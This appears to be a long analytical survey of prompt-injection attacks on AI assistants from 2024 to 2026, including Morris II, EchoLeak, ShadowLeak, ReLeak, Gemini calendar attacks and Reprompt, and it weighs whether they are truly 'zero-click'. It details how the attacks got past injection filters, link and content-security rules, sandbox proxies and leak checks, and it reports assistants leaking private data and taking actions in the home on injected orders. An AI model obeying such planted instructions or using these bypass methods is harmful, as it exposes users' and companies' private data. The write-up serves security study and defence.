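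A second version of the worm used an altered image and did not need retrieval. The researchers built another assistant on LLaVA, an openly available model that can read images, and had it sort each incoming email into spam, messages to answer and messages to forward. They took a real advertisement that the assistant classified as spam and altered its picture, too slightly for a person to notice, until the model classified it as a message to forward. The assistant then chose recipients from the victim's recent correspondence and sent the advertisement on. The researchers needed access to the model's internal values to alter the picture, but this version spread as soon as the email arrived, whereas the text version had to wait for another email to trigger it.

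### How far would it spread?

In January 2025 Cohen and colleagues released a revised paper with a larger test. They ran 3,000 trials on Gemini 1.5 Flash, using 2,000 emails to and from 20 employees of Enron, the energy company whose emails became public after its collapse. When the assistant wrote replies or expanded the user's drafts with 20 old emails in its context, the worm was retrieved, copied itself and leaked data about 20% of the time. The rate was lower when the user supplied only a subject line, because retrieval had less text to match.

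From this they conclude that the worm would infect a new assistant about once in five emails. That figure depends heavily on the size of the mailbox. Each employee's database held only about 100 emails, so the assistant read a fifth of the mailbox each time, and a random selection of 20 emails would have included the worm about as often. In a mailbox of many thousands of messages, the worm would have to be relevant to the new email to be retrieved, and Chang and colleagues later found that untailored text rarely is. In the revised paper, a worm that began with an encyclopedia paragraph about Enron was retrieved much more often than one that began with general greetings.

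The evidence that the prompt survives repeated copying is stronger. The researchers passed it along chains of 20 employees, assuming that retrieval found it each time. The prompt copied itself and leaked data in over 90% of trials up to the 11th employee, and in 40% to 80% by the 20th, depending on the length of the context. In a comparison of four models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept copying it almost perfectly to the end of the chain, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate had dropped to 64%.

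Two details of the revised version limit the threat. The user now has to request a draft and send it, and the draft visibly contains the strange instructions and the private data. An attentive user would not send it, although Cohen and colleagues reasonably object that users should not have to compensate for a flaw in the system. The stolen data also goes to the person the victim is writing to and never reaches the attacker, so the worm can embarrass many people but is poorly suited to theft.

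Because the worm has to copy itself, a filter can look for the copying. The researchers' filter, the Virtual Donkey, compares each generated email with the emails the model had received. In the main test, it caught every worm and wrongly flagged 1.5% of ordinary emails. It was less accurate on a different collection of mail, and the researchers did not test it against an attacker who knew how it worked. Developers could also stop storing incoming mail in the database, but the assistant would then miss recent information.

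A third version of the study appeared at a major security conference in 2025, with the worm renamed RAGworm. According to *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025), each infected assistant infected 20 more within one to three days.

### Prompt Infection: spreading inside one application

Morris II travels between the assistants of different people. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, October 2024) examined how a self-copying prompt spreads among several agents that work for the same user. In the paper's simulated applications, one agent read a web page, email or PDF and passed its output to others, which might query a database or write code. The user only made a normal request. An injection in the document could then travel from the reading agent, which had no access to private data, to an agent that had access, and then to one that could send the data out.

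Lee and Tiwari tested 360 combinations of user request and attack on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. In most attacks, when all agents could see the full message history, the self-copying prompt was 13.92% more successful than a simple injection on GPT-4o and 209% more successful on GPT-3.5. The exception was data theft, where the simple injection did better by an average of 8.48% with more than three agents, probably because copying the prompt made an already complicated task harder. When each agent saw only part of the history, self-copying success was about 20% lower, but the simple injection struggled to get past the second agent.

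In another simulation, agents in a small town talked in random pairs, and one agent was infected at the start. The infection reached every agent in an average of 4.7 turns in a town of 10 and 6.3 turns in a town of 20. It kept spreading only because the prompt also manipulated the agents' memory. Each agent rated the importance of its memories from 1 to 10. GPT-4o gave the prompt an average of 1.94, but 10 when the text included a demand for the top score. Without that demand, the infection died out after three turns.

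Labelling each message with the name of the agent that wrote it reduced the attacks' success rate by only 5%. The labels stopped every attack in the test when combined with a special symbol that set agents' messages apart from the user's. Lee and Tiwari wrote those attacks by hand and caution that automatically generated ones might get through.

### "Zero-click" in March 2024

Cohen and colleagues called Morris II a zero-click worm in the title of their paper's first version. They chose the term because the application processes incoming mail automatically, so the attacker does not have to trick anyone into clicking a link or an attachment. The press adopted it at once, as in Dark Reading's *Zero-Click GenAI Worm Spreads Malware, Poisoning Models* (2024). The discoverers of EchoLeak claimed a zero-click first in 2025, more than a year later.

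The term "zero-click" fits the first version of the worm even in the strict sense, because the assistant read, answered and forwarded mail without its owner's help. It fits the January 2025 version less well, since the user has to request a draft and send it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the term here means only that no click is needed. The application must still index the attacker's message, retrieve it and process it automatically.

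In both versions, however, the researchers wrote the assistant themselves and ran it in a laboratory to avoid releasing a worm. The attack needed no action from the user because they had built the assistant to send replies without approval. In a commercial product, the vendor decides whether to require approval, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledged that very few systems of this kind existed in early 2024. Google classified their report as intended behaviour on 30 January 2024, though its AI red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, later asked to meet them.

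Morris II is therefore good evidence that EchoLeak did not introduce the idea of a zero-click prompt injection or the use of the term for one. It does not contradict the narrower claim that EchoLeak was the first such attack on an office assistant that companies were using. Testing that claim requires examining what Microsoft's product did by itself and what it left to the user.

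## 2025: EchoLeak and the dispute over what counts as zero-click

On 11 June 2025 the security company Aim Security published an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that it called EchoLeak. An outsider sends an employee an email. When the employee later asks Copilot about a subject the email covered, Copilot puts private data into the address of an image, and the data leaves the company as the answer loads. The employee does not have to open the email or click anything. Aim called this the first zero-click attack on an AI agent, and the official severity score lists no user interaction, although no data leaks until the employee asks a question.

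### From discovery to publication

Aim co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, that his team spent about three months figuring out how Copilot worked internally. The team found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft, which tried to fix it in April but found more problems in May. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* dates the final patch to May. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

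Gruss thought five months was very long for such a fix. He said the flaw was so new that it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and educate them. Novelty can only be part of the explanation, because Microsoft had taken nearly as long in 2024 to deal with Rehberger's attack, which also stole data from the same assistant by email.

There are no known victims. Microsoft told Goldman that no customers were affected, and Aim knew of none that were. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the flaw's entry in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws, includes a 14 June assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that recorded no exploitation. Microsoft runs the service and was best placed to look for traces of an attack, but its statement to Goldman did not explain how it had checked.

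### How the data got out

Copilot draws its answers from an employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and chats in Teams, Microsoft's messaging service. Only employees can question it, but anyone can add text to a mailbox by sending an email. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes the attack for Aim Labs, the company's research department. It had to get past several safeguards:

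1. **The injection filter.** Microsoft used classifiers to stop injections before they reached the model. Aim worded its email as instructions to the human recipient and mentioned neither Copilot nor AI, and the classifiers let it through.
2. **The link filter.** Copilot removed links and images that pointed outside the company from its answers. The filter recognised the usual Markdown notation but missed a less common one.
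3. **The content security policy.** The attacker's server was not on Microsoft's list, so the browser would not load the image from it. But a Teams service on the list would fetch material from any address it received, and it passed the request, with the private data in it, to the attacker's server.
4. **The list of sources.** Copilot normally cites the documents behind an answer. The email asked its "recipient" never to refer to it, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out.

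Aim's first version used a link that carried the data in its address, and the victim had to click it, as in Rehberger's attack. The researchers then replaced the link with an image, which the browser would request automatically, and searched the permitted domains for a way past the content security policy.

Microsoft's policy for Bing Chat had allowed images from four domains in 2023, while the policy for Microsoft 365 Copilot had 29 different entries, some of which covered every subdomain of a large service. The list included SharePoint, which companies use for internal websites. A SharePoint function would fetch outside material, but only if the victim had connected to their SharePoint account and accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. Few employees would accept an invitation to a site they had never heard of, so the researchers kept searching the allowed domains until they found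 the Teams service, which needed no invitation.

The victim therefore had to ask a question and click a link in the earliest version, ask a question and accept an invitation in the SharePoint version, and only ask a question in the Teams version.

### An email written for many questions

The attack could work only if Copilot retrieved the email. Ravia explains the problem in terms of a common retrieval method, which compares numerical representations of texts, though Aim did not know whether Copilot used it. A short email on one subject resembles only a few questions. An attacker could study the victim and guess their likely questions, but Ravia expected this to give a poor retrieval rate.

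To make the software more likely to retrieve its email, Aim used a technique it called RAG spraying. The name comes from retrieval-augmented generation, which means answering from retrieved documents. The attacker spreads copies of the same instructions over as many subjects as possible, either in many emails or, as Aim did, in one long email that the software cuts into blocks. Each block then has its own chance of matching a question.

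The researchers also considered a subtler method, making small changes to the characters in a text. A language model may still be able to interpret the altered text, while the embedding model used for retrieval may represent it quite differently. In a test on one of OpenAI's embedding models, the similarity between a text and its altered copy fell as low as 0.7 out of a maximum of 1, which was lower than the similarity between the phrases "Greeting card messages" and "Exploring philosophy of science". But the researchers did not know which embedding model Copilot used, so they could not choose changes that would spread the copies evenly.

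They settled for plain headings. Each section of the email was headed as a complete guide to an office matter, such as the induction of new employees, common personnel questions or leave of absence, and then repeated the instructions. Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics. Ravia gives no success rate and does not describe the test mailbox, so it is unclear how often Copilot would have retrieved the email from among thousands of genuine messages. Chang and colleagues' later experiments with tailored text make the result plausible.

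Spraying removed much of the guesswork that Zenity's 2024 bank-details attack on Copilot had required. An employee who asked only about subjects the email did not cover would probably still have been safe.

### What an attacker could take

The injected text told the model to pick out the most sensitive information available to it, so the attacker did not need to know in advance what there was to steal. According to Ravia, the attack could leak anything in the context window, including the conversation so far, the documents Copilot had retrieved, and details loaded automatically, such as the names of the user and the company.

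The loss therefore depended on what the victim was doing. Someone who asked about parental leave in a new conversation might have exposed little more than a personnel document, but asking the same question after an hour of discussing a planned takeover could have exposed the takeover. Goldman describes Copilot as digging into internal files, but Ravia limits the theft to data in the context window. Rehberger's earlier attack went further in this respect, because it made Copilot search the mailbox for another email.

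The attack could have reached many organisations. Aim needed only an email address at an organisation that used Copilot, and it could send the email from any account. More than 10,000 businesses had Copilot by mid-2024, according to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025). CISA judged that attackers could automate the attack.

### "LLM scope violation"

Aim proposed the term "LLM scope violation" for what the email did. Ravia defined it as instructions from an untrusted source making the model use trusted data in its context window without the user's explicit consent. An email from outside the company should not be able to determine what happens to the company's internal documents.

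Ravia argues for a new term by comparing the attack with older software flaws. A buffer overflow occurs when a program writes more data than the reserved memory can hold. Programmers gave overflows in one area of memory, the stack, their own name, and Ravia thinks this precision was important for developing a specific defence against them. An email like Aim's is hard to recognise as an injection because it could pass for ordinary instructions to a colleague. A defence might do better to look for outside text that triggers access to internal data.

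In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a blog post named after Aim's report, Willison (2025) did not see a new pattern or a need for the term. In his view, the cause is the joining of trusted and untrusted text, which he described in 2022.

The earlier cases support Willison on the history. In the 2023 attack through Zapier, a stranger's web page reached the user's email, and in the Slack AI attack, a message in a public channel reached a key in a private one. Both fit Aim's definition. The term may still help designers, because it suggests a rule that software can enforce without recognising an attack. Reddy and Gujral propose, for example, that an assistant answer from internal sources by default and add outside material only when the user asks for it. This would make Copilot less useful, since many office questions concern both a customer's email and the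 company's own files. Aim had a commercial interest in the term, as it sold a product to detect scope violations.

### Does asking a question count?

Gruss made the strongest zero-click claim, telling Cybersecurity Dive that the attack worked "without requiring any user interaction whatsoever". Ravia is more careful and writes that it required no *specific* user interaction. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* explains that the attack begins when the victim asks Copilot about something mentioned in the email. Reddy and Gujral likewise assume that the victim uses Copilot at least occasionally.

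Gruss compared EchoLeak to zero-click attacks on phones. Goldman explains that Copilot scans the user's emails in the background, reads the message and follows its instructions, which could suggest that the user did not have to ask Copilot a question. Software can index mail in the background for later searches, but indexing alone does not make a language model follow instructions. Ravia says the model receives the email only when retrieval selects it for a question.

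The better argument for "zero-click" is that the victim only has to use Copilot normally, without interacting with the attacker's email. Ravia writes that, to Aim's knowledge, no user behaviour or administrator's setting could have prevented the attack. Taken literally, this is too strong, because an employee who never used Copilot was safe. But a company that pays for an assistant can't reasonably tell its staff not to use it, and warnings about suspicious links would not have helped.

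The comparison with phones fails because EchoLeak gave the attacker less control. An operator with a zero-click phone exploit can choose when to attack, but the attacker in Aim's scenario had to send the email and wait for the user to ask a suitable question, which might happen within the hour or never. The attacker also could not choose what else would be in the context window at that point.

The official score supports Aim's position. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 under CVSS 3.1 and set user interaction to None. NIST, the US standards agency, separately gave it a lower score of 7.5, mainly because it did not count effects beyond the vulnerable component. It also set user interaction to None.

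That choice is hard to reconcile with the definition. According to CERT/CC, the value depends on whether an attacker can exploit the flaw entirely at will or needs another user, or a "user-initiated process", to take part. The user starts Copilot's search by asking a question, so Required seems the better value in version 3.1, and Passive in version 4.0. The user interacts only with Copilot and never with the email, but FIRST's examples of passive interaction include visiting a website that an attacker has altered, and that visitor doesn't knowingly interact with the attacker's code either.

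Changing this one value in the version 3.1 formula would lower Microsoft's score from 9.3 (critical) to 8.2 (high) and NIST's from 7.5 (high) to 6.5 (medium).

The zero-click label also affects ratings under Microsoft's own severity classification for AI flaws, announced in August 2023 (Microsoft, 2023). A prompt injection that steals another user's data is "Critical" if it needs no user interaction, with zero-click as the example, and "Important" if it needs some, such as one or more clicks. The table does not mention questions to the assistant, so a researcher who reports an attack like EchoLeak has a reason to argue that a question is not an interaction and that the flaw is therefore "Critical".

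Nassi and colleagues faced the same problem with their attacks on Gemini, which they reported to Google in February 2025, a month after Aim's discovery. Those attacks began when the user asked Gemini about emails or meetings. The researchers acknowledge that such a request could count as one click or none, so they settled on "1/2-click". They use "0-click" for attacks on applications that automatically run a language model on incoming data, and warn that such attacks may follow. Their example of such an application is Apple Intelligence, which summarises notifications as messages arrive.

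By their standard, EchoLeak is a half-click attack and would probably score 2 out of 3 for user interaction. An email that covered only leave of absence might score 1, since few people ask about leave every week, but an email that covers many subjects can work if the user asks any one of several infrequent questions. "Half" is a reasonable reminder that the user still has to do something, but it is not a measurement.

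EchoLeak needed one action from the victim, an ordinary question that led the assistant to read the poisoned content. Delivery, the harmful action and exfiltration all ran without the victim. EchoLeak was therefore not a zero-click attack in the strict sense, but it was in the looser sense, which allows ordinary requests to the assistant.

### Was it the first?

Versions of Aim's claim to be first also differ in strength. Infosecurity Magazine reported EchoLeak as the first zero-click AI vulnerability. SecurityWeek quotes Aim as calling it "a novel practical attack" on an application built on a language model, whereas the wording in Ravia's text is "the first practical attack".

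The broadest version is wrong because Remoteli.io's Twitter bot had followed strangers' instructions without its owner's help in 2022, and Cohen and colleagues had demonstrated their zero-click worm, Morris II, on a laboratory assistant in March 2024. The claim about practicality is also weak. Rehberger's 2024 attack could steal login codes from Copilot after the user asked a question and clicked a link, and criminals have long profited from attacks that need a click.

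Ravia's narrowest version is more defensible. It concerns a widely used generative AI product and an attack that neither relies on specific user behaviour nor restricts the stolen data. In earlier attacks, Ravia argues, the user had to direct the chatbot to a malicious resource, or the attacker could take only very limited data. The best-known precedents compare as follows:

| Attack | What the user asked the assistant to do | Click needed | What the attacker obtained |
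|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with Zapier, 2023 | Read the attacker's web page | No | A 20-word summary of the latest email |
| Bard, 2023 | Use the attacker's shared document | No | The first 20 words of the conversation |
| Slack AI, 2024 | Find the user's own key | Yes | The key |
| Copilot, Rehberger, 2024 | Discuss the attacker's email | Yes | Sales figures and login codes |
| Copilot, Zenity, 2024 | Find a supplier's bank details | No | No data, but Copilot displayed a false account number |
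| EchoLeak, 2025 | Answer a question on a subject the email covered | No | Sensitive data from the context window |

Ravia's description fits the attacks on ChatGPT and Bard well, but not the one on Slack AI, where retrieval found the attacker's message. The Slack AI attack still needed a click, however. Zenity had already shown that an unopened email could control Copilot's answer to an ordinary question, though no data left the company. The closest precedent is another Zenity demonstration, which sent sensitive data out of Copilot through Bing, apparently without a click. The user triggered it by asking Copilot to summarise an email, and so still pointed Copilot to a particular message.

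Unlike these earlier attacks, EchoLeak stole private data from a widely used product after the user asked only an ordinary question that did not refer to the attacker's content. It was probably the first publicly known attack to do so.

That is compatible with Willison's view of EchoLeak as an "extended variant" of data thefts already seen in a dozen products. He attributes them all to what he calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. The security company Field Effect also noted that similar attacks had preceded EchoLeak and that the technique was essentially prompt injection. In the table of 36 incidents and studies by Brodt and colleagues, EchoLeak passes through the same four stages of their kill chain as the 2024 attacks on Slack AI and Copilot. EchoLeak differed in the steps required of the user, which the table does not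 count, because Aim had combined known techniques so that the victim no longer had to click.

The academic case study by Reddy and Gujral gives less independent support for the claim than its title suggests. They call EchoLeak the first real-world zero-click prompt injection exploit in a production system, but they did not reproduce the attack or run any experiments, and they relied on public information, chiefly Aim's. They also write that earlier attacks were largely considered theoretical because there had been no confirmed real-world breaches, but EchoLeak had no confirmed real-world breaches either. The caption of a table showing which defences should stop each part of the attack describes the results as theoretical, while the text attributes them to "our tests".

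According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now removes embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from outside content, and Microsoft reportedly added options to keep external messages out of some answers. The first change blocks one way for data to leave, and the second can prevent the assistant from reading the attacker's email. Neither change requires the user to approve anything.

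## 2025 and 2026: attacks after EchoLeak, with and without a click

Researchers published many more attacks on assistants in the 18 months after EchoLeak, and they called most of those that needed no link "zero-click". In nearly all of these "zero-click" attacks, the victim still asked the assistant to do something. A few needed no request, because an incoming email or a new entry in a code repository started the agent. Several attacks in 2026 again needed one click, on a link that contained the attacker's instructions and led to the assistant's own website.

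### Gemini: a calendar invitation and a word of thanks

Nassi and colleagues list 14 attack scenarios against Google's Gemini on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant. The attacker puts the injection in the title of a meeting invitation or the subject line of an email. When the victim asks Gemini about upcoming meetings or new mail, the title or subject line enters the context window.

Most of the scenarios then need the victim to say something else. Google had built two safeguards into Gemini. Only the central model could start the specialised agents, and each agent shared only its output, not the rest of its context. But the calendar agent's output included meeting titles, so the injected text reached the central model. This text instructed the central model to wait for a word such as "thanks" and then use a different agent. When the victim thanked Gemini for reading out the calendar,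 Gemini turned on the boiler or the lights, or opened the windows.

On Android phones, Gemini could also open other apps. Opening a Zoom link put the victim on camera in the attacker's meeting. Opening an ordinary web page revealed the phone's IP address, and so its approximate location, and started downloading a file. To steal data, the researchers sent two invitations. One made Gemini write a web address containing the titles of the day's meetings, and the other made it open that address after the victim thanked it, which sent six meeting titles to the researchers' server. A similar attack by email obtained the subject line of another message.

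Nassi and colleagues describe carrying out 11 of the 14 scenarios, all on their own accounts. For disinformation planted in Gemini's memory, they rely on someone else's earlier demonstration. They infer phishing from a test in which Gemini recommended a crowdfunding project and linked to it. They also argue that a worm could spread by the same means as the email theft, but they did not build one. Google's statement in the paper calls the techniques "theoretical", although one of the attacks opened real windows.

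The "1/2-click" label covers only the victim's question about mail or meetings. The attacks on the home and the phone also needed a second remark from the victim before the harmful action. Both remarks are ordinary, but a victim who said nothing more after hearing the list of meetings would have been safe.

### ShadowLeak: theft from OpenAI's own servers

Deep Research is a mode of ChatGPT that OpenAI launched in February 2025. It spends five to 30 minutes working through websites and files, then writes a report, and users can connect it to Gmail and other services. In Radware's *ShadowLeak*, researchers at the security company Radware describe how they used it to steal an employee's name and home address:

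1. The attacker sends an email about a company restructuring, with instructions that can be hidden in tiny or white letters.
2. The victim's mailbox also contains a genuine message from the personnel department with the employee's details.
3. The victim asks Deep Research to go through the day's emails for information about taking on a new employee.
4. The agent reads both messages and opens a web address on the attacker's server that contains the name and home address.

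The researchers needed several attempts to make the last step work. The agent refused a direct order to send the data and refused again when the email presented the order as the user's own wish. It treated the attacker's address as suspicious and searched for it online instead of opening it. The researchers then asked the agent about its tools and learned that one could open addresses directly. ChatGPT also displayed parts of its reasoning, which helped them work out why each attempt had failed.

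Naming the tool in the email sometimes worked, and telling the agent to retry after a failure worked more often. But the agent sometimes opened the address without including the stolen data. The final version of the email told the agent to encode the data first, supposedly for security, so that later checks received only a harmless-looking string. Radware reports a 100% success rate in repeated tests but does not say how many it ran.

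EchoLeak relied on the victim's browser to request an image, but in ShadowLeak, OpenAI's computers opened the attacker's address. A content security policy restricts only the browser, so it could not block the request, and a company monitoring its own network could not see it. Radware also found no limit on the addresses the agent could open that was comparable to OpenAI's check on images.

Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025), a shorter advisory, calls this attack the first server-side data leak in ChatGPT. That is true only in the narrow sense that it was the first to use OpenAI's own browsing tool. Johann Rehberger's 2023 attack through Zapier had already sent data out without using the user's browser, because the WebPilot plugin opened the attacker's address.

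The longer report describes the attack as requiring "no user action", although the third step it lists is waiting for the user's request. Ynetnews' *Israeli firm uncovers ChatGPT vulnerability that leaks data without a click* repeated the claim, saying that the attack needed no interaction "at any stage". The advisory more accurately states that there is no link to click and that ordinary assistant tasks trigger the theft.

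Radware's example request also made the attack easier. The agent had to check every source in that day's mail, so it was very likely to load the poisoned email into its context window. A narrower request, or the same request a day later, might have missed the email.

Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, a week after Aim published EchoLeak. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware and acknowledged it on 3 September.

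Radware later found a variant, ZombieAgent. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026), the attacker gave ChatGPT a list of complete URLs, one for each letter and digit and one for a space. ChatGPT then leaked the data one character at a time by opening the matching URLs in order. Rehberger had used the same technique against OpenAI's image check in 2023.

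### ReLeak: three more ways out of Copilot

The team that discovered EchoLeak worked at Aim Security, which Cato Networks bought in September 2025. On 3 December 2026 the team, now part of Cato's research group, Cato AI Labs, published three more attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot under the name ReLeak. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that the researchers used AI agents to write and test the malicious prompts.

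Each attack begins with an email that the victim does not have to open. Copilot must process the email as part of a normal request, such as TechRadar's example of a user asking it to manage the inbox. This is the same user step as in EchoLeak, so these attacks are also "zero-click" only in the looser sense.

Microsoft's filter against injections did not stop the emails. Copilot rejected a direct instruction but followed one the researchers worded as a routine business requirement for completing the user's task. Aim had got EchoLeak past the filter in a similar way, by addressing its email to a human colleague.

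The three attacks differ in how the data leaves:

| Where Copilot put the data | What contacted the attacker's server | Microsoft's fix |
|---|---|---|
| The address of an image in its answer | Bing, after the browser had requested the image through it | 15 November 2026 |
| A link in a new Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file | A Microsoft background service that processes saved files | 11 November 2026 |
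| A program that Copilot wrote and ran | The program itself | 17 September 2026 |

The image route is the same as EchoLeak's, except that it uses Bing instead of the Teams service. The file route does not depend on the chat window. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* adds that the background service could send the data after the conversation had ended, so closing the chat did not protect the user.

The third route used Copilot's code interpreter, which runs programs in a sandbox that is supposed to be cut off from the internet. The sandbox's settings directed programs to send their traffic through an intermediary. The researchers had Copilot remove those settings, and the program then connected directly. Microsoft rated this flaw 8.6 out of 10.

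Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026 and knew of no affected customers. The researchers demonstrated each of the three routes separately. They complained that Microsoft had made too little progress since EchoLeak. The complaint is fair with regard to the filter, but two of the three routes had little to do with the image rules that Microsoft had tightened. Those two existed because Copilot could create files and run code, and each function needed its own restrictions.

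### Requests that name the poisoned content

On 3 March 2026 Zenity (2026) announced PleaseFix, a family of flaws in agentic browsers, which can operate websites on the user's behalf. The main example was Perplexity's Comet. The attacker sends a calendar invitation with hidden instructions. According to The Decoder's *A calendar invite is all it took to hijack Perplexity's Comet browser*, the attack runs without further help once the user asks Comet to handle the appointment.

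In one version, Comet opened files stored on the user's own computer and sent them to the attacker. In another, it took over the user's account with the password manager 1Password. Either could harm the victim far more than EchoLeak, which could expose only data in the context window.

Zenity's *PerplexedBrowser* is part of the same disclosure, and its key takeaways call the file theft a zero-click exploit that Comet carries out while fulfilling the user's request. The term is looser here than it was for EchoLeak, whose victim never had to mention the attacker's email. Comet's user asks about the attacker's invitation, and would have been safe if they had ignored it.

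GeminiJack, which Noma Security published in December 2025, is closer to EchoLeak. The attacker shared a document, invitation or email with someone at a company that used Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for businesses. When an employee later ran an ordinary search, the assistant retrieved the shared item and sent company data out in the address of an image.

### Agents that start by themselves

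An attack can work without a request from the user only if something else starts the model. Zenity presented a group of attacks called AgentFlayer at the Black Hat conference in August 2025. They affected several products and did not all start in the same way.

The best-known one, AgentFlayer, used ChatGPT's connectors to steal files from services such as Google Drive. Hackread's *AgentFlayer 0-click exploit abuses ChatGPT Connectors to Steal 3rd-party app data* describes a theft in which the user never clicks anything. This attack also depended on an ordinary request, since the user in Zenity's demonstration asked ChatGPT about a document. Radware classes AgentFlayer with EchoLeak as an attack in which the data left when the assistant displayed the attacker's content in the user's window, so someone had to be using ChatGPT. The Jerusalem Post (2025) nevertheless reported that the attacker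 needed only an email address and that the victim did not have to take any deliberate action.

Zenity's attack on Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, meets the strict definition of zero-click. Zenity had set up a customer-service agent that started whenever an email arrived. An attacker could email the agent and receive customer records in the reply. No employee took part at any stage, and the attack needed no image or link because the agent was built to reply to strangers. Remoteli.io's Twitter bot also replied to strangers automatically in 2022, but it had no customer records.

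TRT World's *Israeli cybersecurity firm reveals 'zero-click' hack targeting ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI and Microsoft quickly issued patches, while some other vendors dismissed the findings as intended behaviour. It also lists Salesforce's assistant Einstein among the affected products. In the Einstein attack, the attacker's text arrived as a customer support case, but an employee still had to ask Einstein about the cases.

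An attack can also start automatically in a code repository. On GitHub, anyone can usually open an issue, a public note that reports a bug or asks for a feature, and many projects run automated workflows when one appears. Some of these workflows have an AI agent read the issue and sort or label it. In December 2025 the company Aikido Security named attacks on such workflows PromptPwnd. If the agent can run commands and has access to the project's secret keys, instructions in an issue can make it reveal the keys or change the project.

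The maintainers' settings determine whether PromptPwnd needs anyone's help. Some workflows run when any outsider opens an issue, which makes the attack strictly zero-click. Others run only for people the project already trusts. These settings are configuration rather than a user step, but they control whether the attacker can reach a project at all.

### Links that carry the instructions

Many assistants accept a question in a web address, so a link can open the chat with the question already filled in. If the assistant also submits the question automatically, whoever wrote the link can give the assistant instructions. In 2026 the security company Varonis described four such attacks in *Reprompt*, *SearchLeak*, *RovoBlast* and *CoSnitch*. Zenity Labs found a fifth, AgentForger.

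| Attack | Product | What the discoverers' example obtained | Fixed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reprompt | Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant | The user's name and location, and a summary of the last conversation | By January |
| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search | The title of an email | By 15 June |
| AgentForger | ChatGPT Workspace Agents | A lasting agent with the victim's access | 8 June |
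| RovoBlast | Rovo, the assistant of the software company Atlassian | Internal company data | By August |
| CoSnitch | Copilot Personal with connected apps | A password from an email | 18 August |

An attack that uses a click has several advantages over a poisoned email. The click immediately submits the attacker's text as the user's question, so the attacker does not have to guess what the user will ask, wait for a question, or rely on retrieval to find the text. The assistant runs in a browser where the victim is already logged in. The text also arrives as user input, which the model is supposed to follow, and a filter that examines only emails and web pages will not check it.

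The attacker does have to persuade someone to click, but this is easier than usual because the link leads to a genuine Microsoft, OpenAI or Atlassian address. Even people who check where a link goes will find nothing wrong with it.

Varonis calls Reprompt fundamentally different from EchoLeak because it needs no question from the user, no plugin and no connector. But it needs a click, which EchoLeak did not. Which attack is more dangerous depends on the victim. Someone who uses Copilot all day will probably ask a question that triggers EchoLeak sooner or later, while someone who is logged in but rarely uses it is easier to attack with a Reprompt link.

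### Why links came back after zero-click attacks

Varonis reported CoSnitch, which needed a click, to Microsoft in December 2025. Cato was still finding zero-click attacks on Copilot in the summer of 2026, so the dates do not support the explanation that attackers went back to clicks because zero-click attacks had stopped working. Customers of the phone spyware Pegasus did go back to links for that reason.

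A likelier reason is that vendors had concentrated on text from outside, such as emails and web pages, and treated a question in a link as if the user had typed it. Tenable had already described such links for ChatGPT, and the security company LayerX had described them for Perplexity. Assistants also had far more access by 2026, so an instruction submitted in the user's name could make them search a mailbox, read a company's files or build an agent. In early 2023, such an instruction could expose little beyond a conversation.

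### Reprompt and CoSnitch: the consumer Copilot

In Reprompt, Varonis had to get past two Copilot safeguards. Copilot usually refused to open a web address without a good reason, and it removed private data from the address before opening it. The researchers supplied a reason by disguising the request as a puzzle about a picture. They then told Copilot to do everything twice. In a test with a secret phrase, Copilot removed the phrase from the first request but sent it with the second, because the protection covered only the first.

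The attacker's server answered each request from Copilot with a new instruction, first to send the user's location, then everything Copilot had learned about the user, then a summary of the last conversation. The server could base each instruction on the previous answer. The exchange continued after the victim closed the tab, and the original link did not show what the attacker had taken.

CoSnitch attacked the same assistant. According to Varonis, the ordinary question field in the link now only filled in the text, so the user would still have had to press Enter. A second, undocumented setting in the address removed that step. The researchers learned of this setting by asking Copilot why a link could not submit a question automatically and following up on each technical reason it gave. One answer named the setting and described it as disabled, but it worked when the researchers tried it.

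Varonis describes this flaw as needing no click and no user action, although the victim has to follow the link. In another CoSnitch flaw, the victim had to ask Copilot to summarise the attacker's web page. Hidden text on the page could then save an instruction to Copilot's memory, much as SpAIware had done to ChatGPT in 2024. The instruction stayed until the user found and deleted it, even if they changed their password.

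TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* lists the vulnerability as CVE-2026-24301, with a severity score of 8.8. Microsoft took about eight months to release the fixes. Varonis found no sign that anyone had used the attack.

### SearchLeak: the company Copilot

Varonis found that the technique from Reprompt also worked on Enterprise Search, which Microsoft offers to businesses. Enterprise Search looks through an employee's mail, meetings and files, and it treated the text in a link as instructions as well as search terms. The researchers' link made it find an email and put the email's title in the address of an image.

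Microsoft converted web code in an answer into harmless text only once the answer was complete, so the browser requested the image while the answer was still appearing. The content security policy would have blocked a request to the attacker's server, so the researchers routed the request through Bing, which the policy allowed. Bing's image search fetches a picture from any address it receives, and it passed the title to the attacker.

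In Varonis's worked example, the attacker takes only an email's subject line, but that can be enough to do serious harm because many services put login codes there. Varonis says meeting notes, salary data and acquisition plans were also within reach, since Copilot could read whatever the employee could.

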